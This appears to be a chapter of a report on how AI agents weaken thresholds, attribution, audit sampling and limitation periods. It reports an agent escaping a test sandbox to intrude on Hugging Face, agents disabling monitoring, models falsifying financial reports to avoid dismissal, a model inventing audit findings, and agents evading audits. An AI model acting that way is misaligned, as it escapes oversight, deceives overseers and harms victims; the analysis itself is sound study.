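A reporting threshold, an amount or number above which somebody must report or investigate, makes violations easier to hide by spreading them across many accounts. Suppose an online shop investigates any account that claims more than 50 refunds a month. One account that makes 500 false claims in a month will trigger an investigation, but 20 accounts that make 25 each will not. If the shop has no other check, it will notice none of those 500 claims, and adding a thousand more such accounts would not change that. Random checks of individual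 claims would give each one some chance of being noticed.

Enforcers set thresholds because they cannot examine everything, and for people this compromise is usually sensible. The difficulty of staying under a threshold by spreading activity across many accounts is another latent constraint. A person who wants 20 accounts needs 20 names, addresses and payment cards, must remember which is which, and may need helpers who could reveal the scheme.

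### A music-streaming fraud

From about 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used software to play songs he owned on streaming accounts he had opened in false names, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music pay a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it among rights holders in proportion to how often people play their songs. In October 2017, Smith calculated in an email to himself that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, produced 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, that was $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

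Smith had too few songs to do this without being noticed. Spread over 100 songs, that many streams would be more than 6,600 a day for each, and the services removed songs with implausible totals. In 2018 he told two accomplices that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". An AI music company began supplying thousands of songs a week, and eventually hundreds of thousands, which he released under randomly generated titles and artists' names such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Knuckles". Spread over 200,000 songs, the same number of streams would be about three a day for each.

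He spread the listening across many accounts as well as many songs, so each account seemed to belong to an enthusiastic listener and each song seemed obscure. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He used debit cards in dozens of invented names, and software to hide that the accounts all ran from his home.

The services and distributors noticed parts of the scheme quite early. In March 2018 a distribution company, which places musicians' work on the streaming services, warned Smith that one song fitted the pattern of streaming abuse. By October it had reports from several services and planned to withdraw his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service accused him of fraud, and he demanded to see its proof. He denied everything each time. The indictment mentions three distributors, so losing one did not stop him. WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music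 fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his accounts generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, a daily average about four times the rate he had planned in 2017.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects certain royalties for songwriters from the American streaming services, stopped his payments in March and April 2023. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that the Collective had asked how he could produce so much music so quickly. The enormous catalogue hid the streams, but no human songwriter could plausibly have written that much. The Collective could probably also see the catalogue's full size better than any one service could, because it handled royalties from all of them.

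Detecting a single suspicious song took months, but the scheme as a whole lasted about six years after the first warning. The Collective says it identified the fraud early, which may be true of its own part. Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and he agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

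Smith's software was far simpler than an AI agent. It repeated a fixed routine, while he made the decisions and paid people in America and abroad to type in the details for new accounts, which the indictment describes as labour-intensive. An agent that can fill in web forms would do most of that work, and Smith would not have needed the accomplices whose correspondence with him fills much of the indictment. Replacing Smith himself would have been harder, because somebody had to receive the royalties, and anyone who traces the payments in a fraud of this kind will usually reach a person or company.

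### Bank reports and complaints

Rules against money laundering share the weakness that Smith exploited. American banks must report suspicious transactions that total $5,000 or more, and cash transactions by one customer that total more than $10,000 in a day. But a bank can add up only the transactions it can tell belong together. A launderer with $900,000 could pass $4,500 through each of 200 accounts at several banks. Congress has made it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report, but a prosecutor can bring that charge only after somebody has linked the transactions.

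Launderers traditionally hired people to hold the accounts and make the payments, and each of them took a cut and could become an informant. An agent could run all 200 accounts without taking a cut, and vary the amounts and dates so that no pattern stands out. But banks must check their customers' identities, so the launderer still needs 200 real people, or 200 stolen or forged identities good enough to fool a bank. An agent therefore weakens the threshold, whereas it would defeat one on a website that asks new users only for an email address.

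Enforcement that relies on complaints works in much the same way. A consumer agency with a small staff may open a file on a company only after enough customers complain, say ten. Suppose a company's agents add an unlawful $20 fee to 500,000 bills, and one customer in a thousand complains. If the bills all carry the company's name, the agency receives 500 complaints about it and is very unlikely to miss the problem. If the agents send the bills under 1,000 trading names, each name draws half a complaint on average, and the agency will almost certainly never open a file.

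Agents could also help the victims here. If customers' software read every bill and filed a complaint about every unexplained fee, the complaint rate might rise to one in ten. Each trading name would then attract about 50 complaints, and the threshold would work again. But this requires victims who can see a charge to complain about. Smith took his money from a shared pool, so each honest songwriter received slightly less than they were owed, and nobody received a bill with a false charge.

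### Which AI did it?

Attribution means tracing a detected violation to the agent that committed it and to a principal who answers for it. With people, this usually starts from a body, a face or a signature. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why software offers no such starting point. In their opening story, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, brings in agents built on other companies' models, and consults an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist. The records contain the name and build number of the agent that approved the connection, but nobody admits to having run it.

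Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story involves. The assistant and its 17 copies might count as one agent, because they began identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. The answer depends on the purpose of counting, and they distinguish two. Thin identity connects an act to a human principal, much as banks' customer checks connect a payment to a person. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a sanction can target the one that misbehaved.

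Thin identity is a familiar legal problem, since people have always hidden behind false names and chains of companies. Arbel and colleagues think agents make it much worse, because starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a company. They also point out that even users who intend no harm have a reason to stay hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for something it might do.

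They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law can deter the pair only by punishing both. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair. If a thousand copies pursue one shared goal, the other 999 lose very little when the copy that broke the law is switched off.

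How much the law needs thick identity is disputed. Courts that punish only principals need not decide how many agents there were, except where a statute sets fines or limits per agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that principals may be dead, abroad, penniless or unable to foresee what an agent will do, just as a shop cannot foresee every crime by an employee. They want to put agents inside a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI, that could itself lose money. This would deter only agents that respond sensibly to losses. They argue that agents already adapt to costs, and offer a simulation that lets readers watch language models do so. The models in the toner experiment also reacted to fines, but too erratically to justify much confidence in sanctions aimed at the agent itself. Thin identity matters on either view, because a victim who cannot find a principal has nobody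 to sue.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system carried out from beginning to end. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had altered public models or datasets.

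In a later timeline, Hugging Face reported that the agent had spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Investigators recovered some 17,600 of its actions from between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. Many ran in computing environments that existed only briefly. A person watching a screen would have had little hope of following this. SecurityBrief UK explains that Hugging Face instead uses language models to sort the signals from its security systems into routine and significant ones, and that it discovered the break-in by connecting several significant signals. No single action had to look alarming, because software was already making the links that the odds of detection depend on.

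Attribution took longer. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had recovered thousands of the agents' actions but had not identified who the agents were acting for. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that the company did not yet know which language model had powered them. It could not say whether they used a commercial service, whose provider might have records of the customer, or an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

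On 21 July OpenAI itself announced that the agent was its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI without this announcement. The five days between the two announcements are a poor guide to how quickly victims will usually find out who is responsible, because a large company with a reputation, many employees and regulators watching it has reasons to own up that an anonymous person running a downloaded model does not have.

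California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to Boone, he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this endangers the public and makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community at large. He wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. In the complaint, quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

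OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. At the time of filing, the state had yet to prove Bonta's allegations.

As reported, Bonta's suit is about what OpenAI itself did when it developed and tested its models and made promises about them, so it does not depend on which copy of the agent did what, or on whether software can intend a crime. Nerantzi and Sartor would probably call the break-in a hard AI crime, since the agent acted on its own, but suing over the company's precautions avoids that difficulty. It helps that OpenAI both built and ran the agent. If a customer had been running it, the customer and OpenAI could have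 blamed each other.

### When agents leave better evidence than people

There is a good argument that AI agents should make attribution easier. A bookkeeper who commits fraud leaves false invoices behind, but no record of the files she opened, the alternatives she considered or the order in which she did things. An agent works by sending instructions to other software, and a company can record every instruction with the exact time. Hugging Face rebuilt the July intrusion from the agent's own logs, in more detail than detectives can usually recover after a burglary. The case against Smith, by contrast, drew heavily on emails in which he explained his fraud to accomplices and to himself, and prosecutors would have had less evidence if he had not written them.

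This advantage depends on someone being able to read the logs. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to review 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used analysis agents, which reconstructed the order of events and, according to SecurityBrief UK, separated real damage from decoy activity. Such decoys can make even a complete log hard to interpret. Without similar tools, a small business or a county prosecutor might learn less from the log than from a single carelessly written email.

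The agent must also be unable to tamper with the record. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A bookkeeper can shred papers but rarely controls the office security camera. Logs are much better evidence when a separate system writes them and the agent has no permission to change that system.

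The company that ran an agent usually holds the fullest record of what it did, and that record may incriminate the company. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, telling it to preserve all material related to the intrusion. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Both steps were possible because the attorneys general knew by then which company to contact. An investigator who doesn't yet know the agent's principal cannot send such a letter, and routine deletion may destroy the logs during the search.

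When several companies' agents have worked together, even complete and honest logs may not identify the principal behind an agent's action. Each company can record what its own agents sent and received, but otherwise it has to rely on how the other agents identified themselves. In the story told by Arbel and colleagues, investigators have a name and a build number for the agent that approved the connection, but any program could have supplied both.

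## Audits and inspections that check a sample

Auditors checking whether a company's invoices are genuine rarely read all of them. They read some and draw a conclusion about the rest, a method called audit sampling. Tax offices and food inspectors do much the same. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on sampling in audits of companies listed in America, accepts the resulting uncertainty because examining everything usually takes human auditors too much time and money. The mathematics of sampling still works well when AI agents are involved, but auditors may no longer recognise a false invoice when they read one.

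### How a small sample supports a conclusion

Suppose a share *q* of a very large pile of invoices is false. An invoice picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* invoices picked at random are all genuine with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false invoice, the auditor needs this to be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *q*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the size of the sample:

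*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false invoice needs to check 59 if 5 per cent are false, 299 if 1 per cent are false, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are false. AS 2315 gives an example close to the first figure, in which an auditor who can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of items, and finds none in a sample of 60, may treat the risk that the true rate is higher as acceptably low.

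The formula does not include the total number of invoices. A sample of 59 is enough for a company that receives 10,000 a year and for one whose agents process 10 million, so an agent cannot defeat the auditor by volume alone. It could, however, try to dilute the false invoices. If 500 of 10,000 invoices are false and the agent splits the company's small purchases into 490,000 extra genuine invoices, the false share falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and a sample of 59 has only a 6 per cent chance of including a false one. Auditors can already counter this by sampling dollars instead of invoices and reading the invoice containing each chosen dollar, because splitting purchases into smaller invoices doesn't change the share of the money that is false.

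### Random selection and the auditor's judgment

The formula works only if the invoices are chosen at random, which auditing standards do not require. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish text of the international standard, distinguishes statistical sampling, in which every item has a known probability of selection, from non-statistical sampling, in which the auditor chooses by judgment. Both standards allow either method. An auditor who relies on judgment avoids the cost of designing a statistical sample and may know which items are more likely to be wrong, such as invoices from new suppliers or payments just before the year end, but she cannot calculate the chance that she has missed something.

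Many auditors who think they are choosing files at random are actually choosing haphazardly, meaning without a system. Under the international standard, auditors should avoid predictable habits, such as skipping files that are hard to find or always taking the first entry on a page, and they may not use haphazard selection for statistical sampling. AS 2315 allows haphazard selection as one way to get a representative sample. People are not very good at choosing at random, which matters more if the company under audit is good at noticing patterns.

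### Why a clever opponent cannot beat a lottery

Game theorists began modelling inspections in the 1960s for arms control, and later applied the same models to auditing and pollution. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys this work. In these models, an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who gains by breaking a rule if nobody checks.

Take the restaurant that can save $800 by skipping the yearly service of its fire extinguishers. Suppose that an inspector who visits always notices, makes the owner pay for the service after all and adds a fine of $7,200. If the chance of a visit is *p*, skipping the service earns the owner 800(1 − *p*) − 7,200*p* dollars on average, while complying earns nothing. The two are equal when

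*p* = 800 / (800 + 7,200) = 10 per cent

and at any higher chance the owner does better by complying. Now suppose that the city has 900 restaurants and can visit 100 a year. If it visits them in a fixed rotation, every owner can safely skip the service in eight years out of nine. If it draws 100 names by lot each year, every restaurant has an 11 per cent chance of a visit and skipping never pays. The owner may know the odds, the fine and the method. An AI agent that calculates perfectly and remembers every past visit would do no better than the owner, because earlier draws contain no information about the next one.

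An inspector who chooses visits at random has to keep to the random schedule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that neither side can settle on one choice, because the inspector would rather save the cost of visiting if everybody complies, and everybody would rather cheat if nobody visits. Von Stengel shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) that the inspector can solve this by committing publicly to a random schedule, such as one set by a roulette wheel. The other side then obeys the law for as long as the inspector has visits left.

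An agent in von Stengel's model can count the visits, so once they run out it breaks the law in every remaining period. A restaurant owner could do this too, but an agent could do much more in the weeks that remain, so an inspector should always keep some chance of another visit. The penalty in the model also grows in proportion to the gain. If instead the fine stayed at $7,200 and an agent found a way to make $80,000 from a violation, the city would need a 92 per cent chance of visiting to deter it, a familiar problem with capped fines. Von Stengel also assumes that an inspector who looks at a violation always recognises it, which is reasonable for fire extinguishers but may not be for documents.

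### Habits that an agent can learn

Random selection still works against an AI agent, but selection by judgment works less well because the agent can learn to predict the auditor's choices. A company has to hand over the files its auditor asks for, so it learns which ones she chose. A bookkeeper who sees 60 requests a year might take a decade to realise that the auditor never asks for anything under $500. If copies of one agent worked for 1,000 clients of the same audit firm and pooled what they saw, they would have 60,000 requests to study after one audit season. They could then keep every false invoice below $500, and the auditor would find none of them however many files she read.

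The agents' supplier would have good commercial reasons not to pool clients' data like this, so it is a possibility more than a forecast. Even so, protecting against it takes little extra work. The auditor can still use her judgment to pick the risky items, and add a random sample of all the others.

### Forged documents that agree with one another

A false invoice is easy to write but hard to support, because it should match a purchase order, a delivery note, a ledger entry and a bank payment. A bookkeeper who invents ten purchases has to keep about fifty documents consistent, and she will probably get a date or an account number wrong somewhere. Auditors rely on such mistakes when they compare documents. An AI agent can write all fifty documents and check them against each other before anybody asks for them.

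Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested how well experienced people notice such forgeries. AI coding agents edited 47 of one researcher's genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, replacing the name, address and account details with those of three invented loan applicants. This produced 134 forged files. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they had been altered.

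The reviewers returned 132 judgments, 14 of which cited real evidence of forgery. All 14 relied on mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. Reviewers also thought some transactions looked cropped or edited, but so did transactions in the genuine statements. They found evidence of forgery in 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the package, and none of the 31 without any contradiction.

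Three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 for the whole task, are too few to establish how often professionals catch forgeries. The packages included no genuine files, so nobody knows how many honest applicants these reviewers would have suspected. The researchers are also linked to Scam.ai, a forgery-detection firm with an interest in alarming results. Even so, the 31 consistent files are hard to dismiss, because it is not clear what a more careful reader could have found in them. The other files contained mismatches that Ren and colleagues deliberately left in, but a real forger could use software to find and correct them.

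An auditor who fails to recognise many false invoices needs a much larger sample. If 5 per cent of invoices are false and she recognises every false one she sees, she needs to check 59 random invoices for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only one in ten, each invoice she checks has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a forgery, so she needs 598, and if she recognises none, no sample is large enough.

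An agent may also falsify records when its principal has not asked it to. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models acted as a company's financial manager, read its raw accounts and reported the results to the board. The models were told that continued losses would lead to their dismissal and that they might not be fully monitored. All four reported accurately for 2020 and 2021. For 2022, accuracy fell to 60 per cent for the Gemini and Qwen3 models and 40 per cent for DeepSeek's, but stayed at 100 per cent for GLM's. Some of the inaccurate reports were deliberate falsifications. An auditor could catch these by comparing the report with the raw accounts, unless the agent also had permission to change the accounts.

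Auditors do not yet report large numbers of forgeries. Rakesh Shaunak, who runs the accountancy firm MHA, told City AM that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data (*AI-enhanced deception*). *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that published warnings about invoice fraud do not attribute documented cases to any particular image generator. This is some reassurance, but auditors are least likely to detect, and therefore to count, good forgeries.

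The best defence is evidence outside the agent's control. A company's agent can forge a perfect bank statement, but it cannot change the bank's own records, which an auditor can check by asking the bank directly. AS 2315 also recommends looking at later payments to find purchases that a company left out of its books, because a sample of recorded purchases cannot include unrecorded ones. Outside evidence is weaker when the outside party is fake. An agent that has set up a false supplier can also answer the auditor's email to that supplier, so the auditor may have to visit the supplier's warehouse.

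In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board opened a consultation on changes to three of its international standards. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence for what the board calls "today's digital environment".

### Many copies, one mistake

Agents also make honest mistakes, and because copies of one model tend to repeat the same error, sampling may catch these mistakes better than it catches people's. Suppose the copies all misread invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a fifth of the total. A random sample of 14 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these invoices. The auditor can then follow the international standard, which suggests that when errors share a common feature, she identify every item with that feature and extend her checks to all of them.

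The sample works because she chose it at random, and it would work whether or not the errors were independent. The repetition of an error helps her find it only when it affects a large share of the invoices. If the copies misread one unusual kind of invoice that makes up 0.01 per cent of the total, she would need a sample of nearly 30,000.

Independence matters more when an audit relies on several layers of checking. AS 2315 gives a simple model of the chance that a serious error survives them all:

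*AR* = *IR* × *CR* × *AP* × *TD*

*IR* is the chance that the error arises, *CR* the chance that the company's own controls miss it, *AP* the chance that the auditor's broader checks, such as comparisons with last year's figures, miss it, and *TD* the chance that her detailed tests of individual items miss it. In one of the standard's examples these are 100, 50, 30 and 33 per cent, which gives an overall risk of about 5 per cent. If the company's controls and the auditor's broader checks ran on the same language model, the company's software could, in the worst case, miss every error that the auditor's software misses. Both would then miss the error 30 per cent of the time instead of 15, and the overall risk would double to about 10 per cent.

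AS 2315 defines *AP* as the risk that an auditor's analytical procedures and other relevant substantive tests will miss a misstatement, given that the company's controls have missed it too. An auditor who applies this definition carefully would therefore allow for the possibility that her AI model misses the same errors as her client's. She can do so only if she knows which model her client uses, and it would be safer to use a different one.

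### Checking every transaction

If software can read every accounting entry, auditors might not need to sample. Christopher Alkan, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, reports that the audit platform of EY, one of the largest accountancy firms, processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year. In April 2026 EY gave part of that work to AI agents. Its rival KPMG also intends to analyse "entire data populations instead of sampling". These are the firms' own descriptions of services they sell, but the Dutch financial markets regulator took the change seriously enough to make AI tools in audits a priority for its supervision in 2026.

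Checking every item removes the risk that a sample will miss a rare one. Software can find a single invoice out of ten million that a company paid twice, or a supplier that shares a bank account with an employee. A sample of 59 items would almost never reveal either. Software can also run every night, so it detects problems sooner.

Software that checks every transaction can raise far more false alarms than real ones, even if it rarely flags a good transaction by mistake. Suppose a company makes a million transactions, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are bad. If the software flags 90 per cent of the bad transactions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones, it produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alarms are real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year. If the software wrongly flagged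 only 0.1 per cent of good transactions, nearly half the alarms would be real.

An auditor who can't spend a year checking every alarm can check a random sample of them. With 8 per cent of the alarms real, a sample of 35 has a 95 per cent chance of including a bad transaction, whereas a sample from the whole population would need 2,995 transactions for the same chance. Full checking is therefore very useful for deciding where to sample. An agent that knows what the software looks for will try to keep its false invoices from raising alarms, so the auditor should also sample at random from the transactions the software passed.

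She could have a language model investigate the alarms instead, but she would need to test it first. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted out-of-place words and phrases in documents and asked a model to find them. When the model received the documents in large batches, it found 4 of the 144 planted items. It also reported things that were not in the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and reasons for each. A text search would show that the squirrel was invented, but it would not reveal the 140 items the model missed. An audit firm can measure such misses as the researchers did, by planting errors and counting how many the model finds.

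Even perfect software cannot find a false record by comparing it with other false records. Similarly, AS 2315 notes that an auditor who fails to recognise misstatements in documents will miss them even if she examines every item. Suppose 5 per cent of a million invoices are forgeries, each with a matching purchase order and delivery note. Software that compares the company's documents with one another may find nothing wrong. An auditor who picks 59 invoices at random and visits the suppliers or looks for the goods has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one forgery and a good chance of recognising it. As internal paperwork becomes easier to forge, checking a few items thoroughly against evidence from outside the company's records becomes more useful than reading all of them.

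### Audits of AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties under the Act, chiefly to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

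The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards come largely from financial auditing, where the auditor has a list of transactions to choose from. Some of a developer's work also produces a list. If a company promises a safety review before each important internal use of a model, and records 2,000 such uses in a year, the auditor can draw 59 at random and ask to see the reviews. The Act does not require her to choose at random, but her report must describe her methods and what she reviewed. Unless the company redacts that part, readers of the published version may be able to tell whether she or the company chose the files.

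It is harder to establish whether those files are true. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for her work, but the developer may protect its secrets and security by making her read it on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking. Mismatches between documents were the main clue available to the reviewers in the loan experiment, and an auditor without notes or copies will find them harder to spot. The developer's agents may also have written some of the records, so an auditor has reason to prefer logs that no agent can alter and to interview the employees who did the reviews.

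The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial audits, but must not tie the payment to the findings. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A bad report will probably worry developers more than the fine, because they must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

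Sampling is least informative about the models themselves. An auditor who reads 2,995 real conversations, chosen at random, and finds no dangerous answer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in a thousand contains one. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million does, she would need to read about three million. The Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and somebody who wanted to cause one would ask questions unlike those in ordinary conversations. The auditor can write such questions herself, but she cannot sample them at random, because no list of all possible questions exists. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its answers may not show how it behaves at other times.

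## Limitation periods

A limitation period is the time within which somebody must bring a claim or a prosecution, so an investigator may trace a violation to a company and still be too late to act. Almost every country has such periods, and their basic structure has not changed since at least 1623, according to Wistrich's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Statutes of Limitation*. Legal scholars have written little about how limitation periods apply to AI agents, so conclusions about agents are mostly inferences from the purposes of time limits and from cases about people.

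### Why claims expire

A time limit on lawsuits lets some wrongdoers keep what they took, so it needs a good reason. Ochoa and Wistrich (1997) collect several in *The Puzzling Purposes of Statutes of Limitation*. Witnesses die, move away or forget, and papers disappear, so a court that hears a case late is more likely to get it wrong. Claimants ought to be diligent, and they should not be able to gather evidence for years while an unsuspecting defendant throws his away. Defendants also deserve to be free of the threat of a lawsuit eventually. Until a claim expires, a company may have to hold money back for it, pay for insurance and storage, or put off a merger.

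Fading memory is a weaker reason for limitation periods than it looks, because people forget most quickly at first. Ochoa and Wistrich cite estimates that people recall about 60 per cent of what they learn after 20 minutes, less than 40 per cent after nine hours and about 25 per cent after 30 days. After that they forget slowly, so a witness may remember only slightly less after four years than after one. They ask whether it is worth taking away somebody's claim because recall has dropped from, say, 25 per cent to 20.

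These reasons depend on the assumptions that wrongs usually come to light within a few years, that one wrongdoer commits a manageable number of them, and that much of the evidence is in people's memories. Ochoa and Wistrich also argue that pursuing old wrongs deters very little, because a wrongdoer who has stopped has presumably reformed, and one who hasn't will have committed newer wrongs that are easier to prove. An AI agent need not fit either description. It could do years' worth of harm in one night and then process accounts correctly without having reformed.

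Listokin's *Efficient Time Bars?* (2002) gives an economic reason for time limits in criminal law. Potential criminals discount the future more heavily than society does, so very late punishment is an inefficient way to deter them. Someone who discounts at 30 per cent a year would count a $1,000 fine six years away as about $207, while a company that discounts at 5 per cent would count it as about $746. If the company's agents use the same rate as the company, Listokin's reason for a time limit is less convincing for them than for a burglar.

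### When the clock starts

The simplest clock starts with the act. Write *L* for the detection lag and *F* for the time the claimant then needs to prepare and file a case. With a limitation period of *P* years, the claim survives if

*L* + *F* ≤ *P*

A discovery rule starts the period only when the claimant discovers the wrong or reasonably should have discovered it. A claimant who could not have known sooner still has the full *P* years to file, however long discovery took. A statute of repose sets an outer limit that runs from the act or from the sale of a product, whether or not anybody knew of the harm. *It's About Time* (Eggen, 2017) gives the example of a state with a three-year period from discovery and a ten-year statute of repose. A woman whose illness develops slowly sues less than three years after her diagnosis but 20 years after the product's sale. The discovery rule would allow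 her claim, but the statute of repose bars it.

When American regulators seek penalties, the limitation period often starts at the violation, even if nobody has discovered it yet. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gabelli v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013), the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, sought civil penalties from two men at an investment firm. It alleged that until August 2002 they had secretly let a favoured investor trade in a way that could harm a fund's other investors. It sued in April 2008. A general federal statute gives the government five years to seek penalties, and the SEC argued that the five years should start when it could have discovered the fraud.

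The Court unanimously disagreed. It kept the discovery rule for defrauded victims because most people "do not live in a state of constant investigation". The SEC, by contrast, exists to investigate and can demand an investment adviser's books at any time. The Court also doubted that judges could easily decide when an agency with hundreds of employees knew about a fraud. This reasoning depends on the agency having a fair chance of finding what is wrong in the books it can inspect. That chance shrinks if AI agents make far more entries than its staff can read. The SEC could use AI agents to read the entries, but the five-year limit would apply even if it had none.

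The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), adopted in 2024, combines a discovery rule with an outer limit. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. The identity condition helps people harmed by AI agents, because tracing an agent to a company can take much longer than noticing the harm. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge.

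The ten-year limit is an awkward fit for AI products because companies keep changing them after sale. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does, which is roughly one that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and that changes or increases the danger. If an ordinary update at the end of the ninth year deletes someone's family photographs, the victim has about one year to sue instead of three.

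### 200,000 deductions in one night

Suppose an investment adviser in California uses an AI agent to reconcile its clients' fees. One night in March 2027 the agent wrongly takes $12 from each of 200,000 accounts, or $2.4 million in all, and labels every deduction a fee correction. The firm deletes the agent's logs after 90 days. In March 2033 somebody who has collected old statements from many clients notices the pattern.

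The SEC and the clients have different claims, with different clocks:

| Claim | Time allowed | Deadline | Position in March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: penalty | Five years from the deduction | March 2032 | Expired |
| SEC: return of profits | Five years from the deduction, or ten for knowing or reckless fraud | March 2032 or March 2037 | Alive only if the firm was at least reckless |
| Clients: breach of a written contract | Four years from the breach | March 2031 | Normally expired |
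| Clients: fraud or mistake | Three years from when the client discovered it or should have | Up to March 2036 | Probably alive |

The SEC is a year too late to seek a penalty unless it can find a newer violation, such as a misleading statement the firm sent to clients after March 2028. In 2021, Congress set separate time limits for recovering profits, and the longer one depends on someone's state of mind. If nobody at the firm knew what the agent was doing, the SEC would have to argue that leaving the agent unsupervised with 200,000 accounts was reckless.

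To prove a breach of contract, the clients need only the agreement and a statement showing the deduction, but that claim has normally expired. They can still sue for fraud, but they would have to prove that somebody meant to deceive them, and the log that might have shown who told the agent to do what no longer exists. California also allows three years from discovery for claims based on mistake, so clients who cannot prove fraud may still get their $12 back, though in a state without that rule they might get nothing.

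According to the law firm Jones Walker, a California statute signed in October 2025, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute preserves other defences, presumably including the defence that a claim was filed too late.

The firm will probably argue that the clients' three years began in 2027, when each of them received a statement listing the deduction. A court would ask what a reasonably diligent client would have noticed, and few people query a $12 deduction. Once most clients have agents that read every statement, a judge might decide that clients should have known whatever their software could have detected, which would start the three years much earlier. But even a careful agent would see only one small correction with a plausible label. The evidence that something was wrong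 is the pattern across accounts, which no single client can see.

### What speed adds to delay

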